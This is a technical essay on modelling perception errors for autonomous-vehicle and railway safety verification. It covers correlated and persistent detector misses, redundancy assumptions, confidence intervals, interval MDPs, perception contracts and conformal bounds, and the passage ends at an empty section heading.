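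A detector can miss the same object in many consecutive frames. In one nuScenes scene, Kaul and colleagues found a vehicle directly ahead that the detector missed for 38 frames, or about 19 seconds at the data set's two labelled frames per second. Even if a detector missed the vehicle in half of all frames, it would miss it in 38 consecutive frames only about 4 times in a trillion if its errors were independent.

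Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, built a tracker that accounts for persistent detector failures. A tracker is a program that links detections from frame to frame and estimates which objects exist. Their tracker gives each object a hidden property, "detectable", that follows a two-state Markov chain. While an object is not detectable, the detector cannot report it.

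In their example, a lidar detector found a distant black car for some time, lost it for three steps and then found it again. Suppose that before the gap the tracker put the probability that the car was there at 99.9%, and that the detector's miss rate is 5%. If misses are independent, three in a row have a probability of 0.05³, or 0.000125, and the tracker's probability that the car is still there falls to 11%. If misses tend to persist, and that tendency halves at each step, it falls only to 87.5%. An autonomous car that relied on the independent calculation might accelerate towards a vehicle that was still there.

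The reverse happens with false positives. At one roadside, the detector mistook a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together for a vehicle in several successive frames, with a confidence of only about 0.15 each time. In a simplified calculation, Motro and Ghosh show that a tracker that treats these detections as independent evidence could assign a 99.8% probability to the vehicle being real.

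They tested both changes on ten recorded drives with 281 vehicles. Allowing for persistent misses raised a standard tracking score (maximum 100) from 86.4 to 86.6 for a strong lidar detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 for a weaker one. Allowing for persistent false positives raised the scores much more, from 81.4 to 86.6 and from 60.6 to 74.7. Persistent misses can still be dangerous despite the small gain, because the score averages over all vehicles and frames, while a single long gap in detection may be enough to cause a crash.

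More recently, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (*TRIM*, 2026) trained a monitor to predict from a lidar detector's internal signals whether the detector is missing an object in the road corridor ahead. They measured how often the monitor ranks a frame with a miss above a frame without one, which would be 50% by chance. Using four frames instead of one raised this from 68.6% to 70.4%. A similar monitor predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as current ones, at 68.7% compared with 69.2%. If the causes of misses changed completely from frame to frame, such predictions would do no better than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that persistent errors may contribute to this predictability. Another possible reason is that a crowded street is usually still crowded 1.5 seconds later.

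### Short gaps, long gaps and changing labels

In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested how gaps in detection affect driving by Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They replaced the output of Apollo's own detector with a list of objects from a simulator. The simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light, while a two-state Markov chain removed that vehicle from the list some of the time. They varied the long-run detection rate from 0 to 100% and the average time between changes of state up to 10 seconds, with at least 30 runs per experiment.

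Apollo avoided collisions more often as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates brought no further improvement. The length of the longest gap had a much greater effect. Even at a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if all the gaps were short. The error chains were synthetic, so these results show how Apollo responds to gaps, not how long a real detector's gaps last.

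In another test, a pedestrian crossed the road and the simulator reported them correctly in every frame, but sometimes as a new object. Apollo then had no earlier positions to calculate the pedestrian's speed from. As the probability of losing track approached 0.5 per frame, Apollo stopped predicting the pedestrian's path and did not brake. A model that records only "reported" or "not reported" would count this as perfect detection.

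The group based this test on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's lidar registered the woman repeatedly over several seconds, according to *Blind Spot*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But the system switched her label between car, bicycle and "other", and each switch reset the tracking. The system therefore did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around what it had classed as a stationary obstacle.

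WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the SUV's self-driving system identified the pedestrian as a bicycle on a collision course 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely. The system's design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and police said the safety operator was watching a television programme.

A confusion matrix would count each wrong label as an error in its own frame, but it has no entry for a change of label between frames. In Tempe, a consistent label might have helped, even a wrong one. If the system had classified the woman as a bicycle throughout, the tracker could have measured her speed. To capture such a case, a model has to include the previous label in its state and treat the tracker's reset as an event.

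### From missed frames to a crash

As part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, Salay and colleagues worked out how missed detections in single frames combine to cause a crash. They first identified a dangerous driving situation, then found which sequences of errors would cause an accident in it, and finally asked how often the detector makes each error.

Their example is a car approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 40 kilometres per hour. A PointPillars lidar detector delivers ten frames per second, and a tracker keeps tracking the vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. The group calculated from physics and simulation that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. A crash therefore requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses. The longest approach in the study takes 55 frames.

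If every frame has the same independent miss probability p, the probability of at least 14 misses is

Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. For p, the group used the measured miss rate plus a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence:

| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Rate with margin | Probability of 14 or more misses |
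|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.0000115 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.00206 |

Weighted by how common each type of scene is, the bound is about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Crowded scenes account for 89% of it, even though their measured miss rate is lower, because the group had only 67 crowded frames and had to add a large margin. Testing more crowded frames could reduce the bound without changing the detector.

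The group assumes that the car meets a stationary vehicle every 500 metres. At full speed that is 80 approaches an hour, so the bound allows about one crash in 125 hours of driving. That rate is far too high for a real car, but it is an upper limit, because the bound counts any 14 misses as a crash, even if they are scattered across the approach and the tracker never loses the vehicle.

This caution does not make up for the independence assumption. If the miss rate for ordinary scenes stays at 6.7% but a miss follows a miss with probability 0.8, the average gap in detection lasts half a second, and 14 misses in a row happen in about 3% of approaches, almost 3,000 times the figure in the table. Salay and colleagues acknowledge the problem for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame once it has missed them in one. If 1 in 1,000 stationary vehicles were like this, they would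 add 0.001 to the crash probability, ten times the whole bound. The average miss rate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points, well within the group's margin for sampling error.

### Six channels on a freight train

Engineers often add a second detector to catch what the first misses. They then multiply the two detectors' error rates, as they would multiply one detector's error rates across frames. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses this method to assess driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 kilometres per hour on ordinary railway lines.

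Their basic unit is a module with two channels, each with its own camera. One uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does, so it misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it. (Faults in the voting component and the other hardware hardly affect the result.) If each channel misses 4% of obstacles and the misses are independent, the module misses

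0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.

The group assumes that the train encounters an obstacle or degraded sensor data twice in 24 hours. A single module would then fail dangerously about 0.00013 times per hour, or once in 7,500 hours. (The paper gives 0.00006, which does not match its own factors, but the final result is correct.) This falls far short of the group's target of at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours.

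They therefore combine three modules in a "three-out-of-three" arrangement. The train continues only if all three modules agree that the track is clear, and any disagreement makes it brake. An obstacle goes unreported only if all three modules miss it, which gives a rate of

(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

That is about 290 times better than the target. The group concludes that such a system could be certified with cameras alone. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), a later technical report from the same project, keeps the design and the requirement for independent channels.

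The arrangement increases needless stops, because a false alarm from any of the six channels can stop the train. If each channel raised a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 clear stretches of track, independently of the others, the train would stop needlessly on about 6 in 1,000.

Since 0.0016³ is 0.04⁶, the calculation is valid only if six channels fail independently. If 1 obstacle in 800,000 were invisible to all six for some common reason, that alone would put the train over its limit. Testing the claim directly is hardly possible, because the group would need about 700 million test obstacles without a joint miss to show with 95% confidence that all six channels miss the same obstacle no more than 4 times in a billion. Redundancy is attractive because it appears to make such a test unnecessary, as measuring a 4% miss rate takes only a few thousand images.

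### How channels come to fail together

Two channels can fail together even if they share no hardware, software or training data, because they look at the same obstacle. Suppose 95% of obstacles are easy and each channel misses 1% of them. The other 5% are hard, perhaps because they are dark and lie in shadow, and each channel misses 61% of those. The average miss rate is still 4%. Suppose also that for any given type of obstacle the channels err independently. Both channels in a module then miss

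0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.61² = 0.0187

of all obstacles, nearly 12 times the 0.0016 in the study. With six channels the gap becomes enormous:

| Assumption about the six channels | Share of obstacles all six miss | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 in a billion | 2.9 billion hours |
| 5% of obstacles are hard for every channel | 0.26% | 4,700 hours |
| All miss the same obstacles | 4% | 300 hours |
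| *Target* | *1.2 in a million* | *10 million hours* |

If q₁ and q₂ are the miss rates of two channels for a particular type of obstacle, then the average joint miss rate is

average(q₁ × q₂) = average(q₁) × average(q₂) + Cov(q₁, q₂).

The covariance term is positive if the same obstacles are hard for both channels and negative if obstacles that are hard for one are easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair does better than independence predicts, which is the argument for combining different sensors. For example, a black car at night is hard for a camera and may be hard for lidar too, but radar doesn't depend on paint or daylight.

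Shared training data can increase the covariance. If no overturned trailer appears in a data set, two networks trained on it may both fail to recognise one. The railway standard EN 50129 reflects a similar concern by accepting redundancy as a defence only against random hardware faults, as Gleirscher and colleagues point out. A flaw in a trained network is systematic, so a copy will repeat it. They propose certifying the detector under ANSI/UL 4600 instead, which can take such flaws into account.

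They also propose a test for independence. For each test image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's output. A chi-squared test, a standard check for statistical association, then determines whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure. However, two channels can rely on different pixels and still miss the same obstacle. For example, one might rely on edges and the other on colour, and both might miss a grey object in fog because it has neither clear edges nor distinctive colour. Comparing which obstacles each channel misses would be a more direct test.

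The group deals with fog, snow and sandstorms separately. They expect at least one channel to detect that its images have become uniform or noisy and to raise a fault, which stops the train. This works for an image with no visible shapes, but light fog that leaves the rails visible and hides a distant obstacle may not trigger the fault.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured joint failures and found that neural networks performing the same task made correlated errors. To imitate different sensors, they also gave networks up to five two-dimensional views of three-dimensional handwritten digits. This lowered the correlation more effectively, but not enough to allow the reduction in test data that independence would. Handwritten digits differ too much from obstacles on a railway line for the experiment to supply a correlation for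 a train, but it shows that separate networks and separate views do not by themselves justify multiplying error rates.

### When failures coincide with danger

Errors can also depend on how dangerous the situation is. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) combines hazards and detector failures in one Markov model. The car is either in normal conditions or facing a hazard, which it may recognise at once, recognise late or overlook. Each of these states can have its own probability of leading to an accident.

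The group estimated how often hazards occur from drone recordings of German motorways. They counted a hazard whenever two vehicles could collide within five seconds under pessimistic assumptions about braking and acceleration. On average, a hazard began 18 seconds after the previous one ended and lasted about 4 seconds. The group assumed small accident probabilities for overlooked hazards and calculated the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, just over a year of non-stop driving. That probability was almost 2% if the car overlooked 1 hazard in 10,000 and about 8% if it overlooked 5 in 10,000.

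In this model, the average duration of an overlooked hazard made no visible difference because every overlooked hazard has the same accident probability, whether it lasts one second or ten. The result seems to contradict the experiments with Apollo, but it follows from this assumption and is not evidence that long gaps are harmless.

The error rate in this model is the probability of a miss given a hazard, which a test on ordinary driving may not measure. Suppose 1 in 20 encounters is hazardous, and a detector misses 10% of vehicles in those encounters but only 1% of vehicles overall. A modeller who uses the 1% rate for every encounter will estimate that 0.05% of encounters involve an overlooked hazard, when the true share is 0.5%.

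Popov and colleagues note that detection may be especially hard in hazardous surroundings, and that the hazards a detector misses may differ in kind from those it recognises. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van is both hard to see and close to the car. Salay and colleagues mention that rain both makes roads slippery and reduces visibility. The dependence can also reduce errors in dangerous situations, since a dangerously close vehicle fills more of the image and is usually easier to detect. Only a test on hazardous situations can show which effect is stronger.

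### What it costs to model dependence

The obvious remedy for errors that persist over time is an extra hidden state, such as "missing" or "detectable". Estimating a and b requires labelled video, because separate photographs don't show what follows a miss. With a miss rate of 10% and a persistence of 0.8, it takes about 8,000 video frames to estimate the miss rate as precisely as 1,000 independent photographs would.

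Two states may still be too few. With a persistence of 0.8, only about 1 run of misses in 3,900 would last 38 frames or more, yet such a run turned up in the nuScenes data. Most gaps may be short while a few objects stay invisible throughout. A model can represent this by drawing each obstacle's type once, at the start of the approach:

```
[appear] !seen_yet -> 0.999 : (seen_yet'=true) & (unusual'=false)
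                    + 0.001 : (seen_yet'=true) & (unusual'=true);
```

The miss rate at every later look then depends on `unusual`. The 0.001 probability of an unusual obstacle is hard to measure, because a test set of 1,000 obstacles would contain only one on average.

Each hidden yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so giving each of six channels its own "missing" state could multiply the number by 64. The smallest of the KI-LOK models would then have about 17 million states, roughly the size at which the Düsseldorf group abandoned its search.

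A joint confusion matrix across detectors removes the need to assume that their errors are independent, as it would for TaxiNet's position and heading estimates. If each channel either reports an obstacle or doesn't, two channels have four combinations of reports and six have 64. The amount of data needed depends on how rare joint misses are. If two channels each miss 4% of obstacles independently, it takes about 62,500 obstacles to collect 100 joint misses. If hard obstacles raise the joint miss rate to 1.87%, about 5,300 are enough. Strong dependence between two channels therefore takes fairly little data to discover, even though independence among six is almost impossible to prove.

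Without joint data, the modeller can use a worst-case bound. However the misses depend on one another, the probability that they all happen is at most the smallest of their individual probabilities. This bound is 0.1 for the five-look vehicle and 4% of obstacles for the freight train. In the stationary-vehicle example, the average number of misses in 55 frames is 55 × 0.067, or 3.7, so at least 14 misses can happen in at most 3.7/14, or 26%, of approaches, compared with 0.00115% under independence. These bounds are conservative, but they are usually too high to support a claim of safety.

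*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applies Salay's method to a camera detector without multiplying error rates across frames. It uses the single-frame miss rate directly, which in effect treats every missed frame as the start of a crash. The rate is still 23% after excluding two groups of conditions in which the detector was unreliable. The final bound is about 2,300 times that of Salay and colleagues, but the detectors and test images also differ, so the lack of multiplication explains only part of the gap.

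Limiting the persistence of misses gives a more useful bound than assuming the complete worst case. If the probability of a miss after a miss is at most a, however long the run has already lasted, the five-look vehicle crashes with probability at most π × a⁴. With a miss rate π of 10% and a = 0.8, reducing the miss rate to 1% lowers this bound from 0.041 to 0.0041. Halving a to 0.4 while leaving the miss rate at 10% lowers it further, to 0.0026. An engineer who can't do both should therefore work on shortening the runs of misses, for example by adding a sensor that does not fail under the same conditions.

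## Can the model be made to err on the safe side?

The bounds on persistent misses assume that the basic miss rate is known, but someone has to estimate it from a limited test. If a detector misses 10 obstacles in 100 independent looks, the point estimate (the single value that best fits the count) is 10%, which gives the five-look vehicle a crash probability of 1 in 100,000. But a detector with a true miss rate of 7% or 14% could easily have produced the same count.

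### The range behind a measured rate

A Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. At 95% confidence, its lower end is the rate at which 10 or more misses in 100 looks would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its upper end is the rate at which 10 or fewer would. For k misses in n looks,

lower = BetaInv(0.025; k, n − k + 1)

upper = BetaInv(0.975; k + 1, n − k),

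where BetaInv(x; a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has a share x of its probability. Ten misses in 100 give an interval from 0.049 to 0.176. The five-look crash probability then lies anywhere between 0.049⁵, or 1 in 3.5 million, and 0.176⁵, or 1 in 5,900. These differ by a factor of about 600, because the fifth power magnifies the uncertainty. It would take about 1,800 looks with the same share of misses to bring the upper figure down to twice the point estimate.

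An error that never occurs in testing, like the one in TaxiNet, can still have a nonzero rate. With no misses in 100 looks, the confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 0 to 3.6%.

Other formulas give narrower intervals than Clopper-Pearson. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) rejected one common choice, the Wilson interval, because a nominal 95% Wilson interval can contain the true rate less than 95% of the time, especially for rates near 0 or 1. A Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, whatever the sample size.

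In a model with many rates, every interval must contain its true rate. If each of 20 intervals has a 5% chance of excluding its true rate, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 100%. The usual remedy is to use the union bound, by which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. To be 95% confident in all 20 intervals, the modeller computes each at 99.75% confidence. The interval for 10 misses in 100 then widens to about 0.031 to 0.222, and the highest crash probability triples. Scarbro and Mangal point out that this is often more cautious than necessary. The counts in one row of a confusion matrix come from the same images, so their errors overlap, and the union bound doesn't account for that overlap.

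### Letting the model checker pick the worst value

An interval MDP carries these ranges into the model. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, define it as an MDP in which every transition has a lower and an upper bound in place of a single probability. For each state and action, the lower bounds must add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, so that some proper distribution fits between them. An imaginary opponent called "nature" picks the distribution. In PRISM, the rule for a look becomes:

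```
  [] !braking & misses<5 -> [0.824,0.951] : (braking'=true)
                          + [0.049,0.176] : (misses'=misses+1);
```

The worst-case equation is pₖ = max(q × pₖ₊₁), with q anywhere from 0.049 to 0.176. The maximum is always at the upper end, so p₀ = 0.176⁵ = 0.00017.

With more than two outcomes, the probabilities compete with one another because they must add up to 1. A model checker can find the worst combination by first giving every outcome its lower bound. It then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous outcome until that one reaches its upper bound, then to the next most dangerous, and so on. Take the heading-only TaxiNet loop when the aircraft points right. The lower bounds below add up to 0.94, which leaves 0.06 to distribute:

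| Report | Effect | Approximate range | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Aircraft exceeds the heading limit | 0.09–0.12 | 0.12 |
| Straight | Aircraft keeps pointing right | 0.36–0.40 | 0.39 |
| Right | Aircraft straightens up | 0.49–0.54 | 0.49 |

The model allows the error rate to change at every step, whereas a real detector presumably has one true rate for each state. Suppose an accident requires a miss at one look and a detection at the next, as could happen to the car on the railway crossing. If one fixed miss rate applies to both looks, the worst probability is 0.176 × 0.824, or 0.145. If the rate can be high for the first look and low for the second, it is 0.176 × 0.951, or 0.167. The larger figure is safe to use but probably overstates the worst case for a real detector.

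A lower bound of zero causes a different problem, because nature can then remove the transition. A train that waits until its detector reports a clear track will eventually leave if the probability of that report is at least 0.001 at each look, but it may wait for ever if the range starts at 0. Bahmani and colleagues show that the methods for ordinary MDPs largely work for interval MDPs when no range starts at zero, but that interval MDPs with such ranges need methods designed for two-player games. The Clopper-Pearson interval for an error that never occurred in testing starts at zero, so the modeller has to either deal with this case or replace the zero with a tiny positive number.

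### Intervals that hold throughout a distance bin

FACT computes confidence intervals for TaxiNet's accident probability, and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* puts a Clopper-Pearson interval on each cell of a confusion matrix. Both treat the detector's behaviour as constant within each cell. But a detector normally does better at 30 metres than at 40, and a bin covering that range has only one average miss rate.

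*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this as well. Its aim is a conservative abstraction, a model whose lowest computed probability of staying safe is never above the true one. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin. For overall confidence 1 − α and |S| bins, the union bound requires a confidence of 1 − α/|S| for each.
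3. Fit a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped function, to the detection results at all distances. Let δ be the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values within a bin. Lower the bottom of that bin's interval by δ and raise the top by δ.

The group first tried the method on an artificial detector that finds an obstacle at x metres with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))). Across the bin from 30 to 40 metres, this probability falls from 62% to 38% and averages about 50%. A large test would give a narrow interval around 50%, which excludes the true probability at both ends of the bin. The third step extends the interval by δ, which is 0.245 here, on both sides because the average could in principle lie close to either extreme. The interval then covers roughly 25% to 75%, twice the true spread.

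Wide bins therefore need a large enlargement, while narrow ones contain little data. With this artificial detector and 100 looks per metre, the margins on either side of 50% near 35 metres would be as follows, before any correction for the number of bins:

| Bin width | Looks in the bin | Sampling margin | Enlargement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.245 | 0.276 |
| 1 m | 100 | 0.102 | 0.025 | 0.127 |
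| 0.1 m | 10 | 0.313 | 0.002 | 0.315 |

The group's theorem requires that the model of the controller and the vehicle include every movement the real vehicle can make, and that the true detection probability vary by no more than δ within each bin. If both conditions hold, then with confidence of at least 1 − α, the vehicle's true probability of staying safe lies between the lowest and highest values that the model checker computes.

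The proof follows one step of the loop. At any distance, the true detection probability lies within the range for that distance's bin. After either a detection or a miss, the real vehicle's next state is among those the model allows. The real system's behavior is therefore one of the choices available to nature in the model.

The second condition is the weak point because nobody knows the true variation within a bin. The group uses the fitted curve as a substitute and leaves the theoretical question of when this is justified to future work. A logistic curve is smooth and either only rises or only falls, so it can miss a local drop in detection. Suppose that within a 5-metre bin the detector finds the obstacle 90% of the time, except over one metre where a reflection lowers the rate to 10%. The average is 74%. If the fitted curve changes by only 5 percentage points across the bin, the enlarged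 interval covers about 69% to 79%, which contains neither true value.

### An emergency braking test

The group tested the method on a car with automatic emergency braking that approaches a stationary obstacle. At each step, the controller computes the time to a collision at the current speed and an index of how much room is left for braking. It compares both with thresholds to decide whether to brake fully, lightly or not at all. If the detector misses the obstacle, the car does not brake at that step, even if it was braking a moment earlier. The car is considered safe if it stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle.

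With the artificial detector, the computed range contained the true safety probability at every bin width. Without the third step, it did so only for very small bins. An enlargement of 70% of δ was still enough, so the full method was more conservative than necessary, at least in this test.

The second test used the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle and a version of the neural network YOLO11 as the detector. To measure detection rates, the group drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second from about 210 metres away, which produced 181,000 data points. It then ran the complete braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, so the true crash probability was between 0.62 and 0.70 at 95% confidence.

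The group compared this result with the ranges from four models. (Even a model with point estimates gives a range, because dividing distance and speed into intervals leaves open choices.)

| Model of the detector | Did its range contain the measured result? |
|---|---|
| Intervals with enlargement | At every bin width |
| Intervals without enlargement | Only with small bins |
| Confidence intervals of the logistic curve alone | Not with small bins |
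| Point estimates for each bin | Never |

The failure of the point estimates is notable because Badithela and colleagues used such estimates to build their distance-based model, and because 181,000 data points seem like plenty. More data would not have helped much, since the variation within a bin doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

An engineer also needs the range to be narrow, because a range from 0 to 1 always contains the true value. The group describes its ranges as quite conservative for wide bins. This car crashes two times out of three, so rejecting it didn't require a precise model. A car that should crash once in 100,000 approaches is a harder case. If the detector misses 0.1% of the time at close range but the curve changes by 2 percentage points within the bin, the model has to allow for a miss rate of at least 2%.

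### What the braking guarantee still assumes

The theorem doesn't cover everything that could make the detection rates wrong. The estimates below are rough calculations from the published set-up, not results of the study.

The 181,000 data points come from 500 runs, or about 362 frames per run, and the interval formula treats every frame as an independent sample. If the frames are spread evenly over the 210 metres, each 5-metre bin gets eight or nine from each run, about 4,300 in all. For a detection rate of 90%, the 95% margin is then 0.9 percentage points. If the frames from one run within a bin are nearly identical, the bin effectively contains about 500 independent samples, and the margin should be 2.6 points. The enlargement may make up the difference where the curve is steep, but it adds almost nothing where the curve is flat.

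The speeds differ too. The model assumes that detection depends on distance alone, but hard braking tilts a camera forward, and the view changes more than three times as much between frames at 20 metres per second as at 6. The computed ranges still contained the result at the higher speed, so any effect was too small to push it outside them. Every data point shows the same red Prius, so the intervals give no information about detecting a grey van or a pedestrian.

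Correlated misses are the most serious omission. In the model, the detector's errors are independent given the state. The worst-case analysis can use a high miss rate, but never one above the interval's upper bound, even after several misses in a row. The five-look vehicle's crash probability with persistent misses, 0.041, is therefore about 240 times the model's worst case of 0.00017, although the average miss rate of 10% lies well inside the interval. The interval would be conservative here only if it included the probability of a miss after any sequence of earlier misses.

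### Bounding the error instead of its probability

A proof can avoid the independence assumption by not using error probabilities. Instead, it can use a perception contract, which states which reports the detector may give for each true state. Mitra and colleagues explain that the contract must satisfy conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the detector's reports stay within the contract, and correctness means that the system is safe for every sequence of reports the contract permits.

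The proof for ground robots with a maximum sensor error Δ uses the simplest kind of contract, a single error bound for all states. Mitra and colleagues consider this too restrictive when the surroundings vary a lot, because the bound has to allow for the detector's worst conditions everywhere. A contract can instead be strict only where errors are dangerous.

For example, suppose a car must stay within 1 metre of the lane's centre, and at each step it moves 0.2 metres sideways towards where the detector places the centre. When the car is within 0.8 metres of the true centre, any detector error is safe, because even a move in the wrong direction leaves the car within 1 metre. Farther out, the car must move towards the centre, and it will if the error is below 0.8 metres. The contract therefore allows any error within 0.8 metres of the centre and only errors below 0.8 metres farther out. A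 single bound of 0.8 metres would reject a detector that is sometimes wrong by 0.9 metres when the car is near the centre, where that error is harmless.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) applies the idea to a lane-keeping car. Its network, LaneNet, marks the pixels that belong to lane markings, and further software fits curves to them and calculates the car's position and heading. Mitra and colleagues describe how such contracts are found by optimisation, which searches only contracts that guarantee safety and selects the one that covers the most recorded reports. How often the detector breaks the contract remains an open question.

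Engineers have to answer this from data, because the contract refers to the car's true position, not pixels. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) contrasts this approach with using a model checker to derive the weakest assumptions for a detector. Those assumptions don't depend on how any actual detector behaves, whereas a contract takes the real detector's data into account from the start.

Researchers working on automated landing used contracts to find the conditions in which a vision system is safe. They started by building a contract for a wide range of conditions. If they could not satisfy both requirements, they removed some conditions and tried again. This gave them ranges of ambient light and sun angle within which the proof holds.

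Contracts are too cautious for a detector that occasionally overlooks a pedestrian at close range, for the same reason as a margin Δ and a worst-case check with unlimited misses. If the contract permits such misses, the proof fails, and if the contract forbids them, the detector violates it.

### Error bounds that cover a whole run

The data used to check a contract can never rule out a larger error. Conformal prediction attaches a probability to that risk. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the basic procedure. Measure the error in K independent trials and sort the results. For a permitted failure probability δ, take the error in position

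p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The error in a new trial from the same source is at most this value with probability at least 1 − δ. With 99 trials and δ = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest error. No assumption about the shape of the error distribution is necessary, but the trials must be independent or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

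Successive frames do not meet this condition. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem by treating a complete run as one trial and recording its largest error. The errors within a run may then depend on each other in any way, which the braking model could not allow.

The group computes a separate bound for each region of the state space, an idea introduced in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), and divides the permitted failure probability among the regions. A search algorithm chooses the regions so that the bounds are tight where the system spends most of its time and early in the run, when errors have the longest to accumulate. Verisig, a verification tool, then calculates every state the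 system can reach if the errors stay within the bounds. With 95% confidence, an entire run remains inside the calculated set.

One test used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated its position from blurred images. The group simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps, of which 1,500 served to compute the bounds and 2,000 to check them. It compared the results with an earlier conformal method whose bounds depend on time instead of state:

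| Error bounds | Total size of the reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By state, 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| By state, 2 regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| By time, best version | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

A smaller set makes it easier to show that the system avoids danger. Using seven regions made the set 21% smaller than the best time-based bounds did, but using two made it almost twice as large. For a small racing car with lidar, the gain was slight, and the group could prove a distance of 21 centimetres from the wall instead of 20. More than 97% of test runs stayed within those bounds, although the target was 95%. The group suspects that the union bound over the regions made the bounds wider than necessary.

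The guarantee leaves up to 1 run in 20 uncovered, which is far too many for a train or a car. Lowering that to 1 in 100,000 would take at least 99,999 calibration runs, even with a single region. The bound would then be the largest error in any of those runs, so one complete miss could make it useless. New runs must also resemble the calibration runs, so a new controller that takes the car to different places may invalidate the bounds. Scarbro and Mangal note that error rates measured separately for each state avoid this problem because they don't depend on how often the vehicle visits a state.

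### Correcting a report before the controller acts on it

If a detector breaks its contract, engineers can retrain it, redesign the controller or correct the reports. *VISION-SLS* (2026) designs the controller and the planned path together with a calibrated error bound. In a simulated racing task, it kept the car safe in 100% of runs, compared with 93% for an earlier method. Its guarantee holds only if the error bound is valid.

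*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) leaves the detector and the controller unchanged and adds a component between them. A contract lists the permitted reports for each true state. The new component uses this contract to infer which true states could have produced a given report. It then picks the riskiest of these states, for instance the one closest to the car in front, and passes the controller the report that a perfect detector would give in that state.

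This preserves safety as long as the true state is among the inferred ones and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition resembles the ranking of states in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, and it would not hold for the car on the railway crossing.

The group trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of reports and true states to produce the inferred sets. It then simulated a car that follows another vehicle and keeps its lane, with YOLOv8 and LaneNet as detectors. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers made 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but in only 9 with the real detectors, all in clear weather. The correction made it safe in 33 of the other 45, and the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

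The rescue rate depended heavily on the controller:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

In the 12 failures, the true state was outside the inferred set at some point. This happened for 8.8% of the readings in separate test data, so the safety theorem would not apply to many complete drives. The 33 rescues are good evidence that the method helps, but they are test results that the proof does not cover.

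### When caution stops the vehicle

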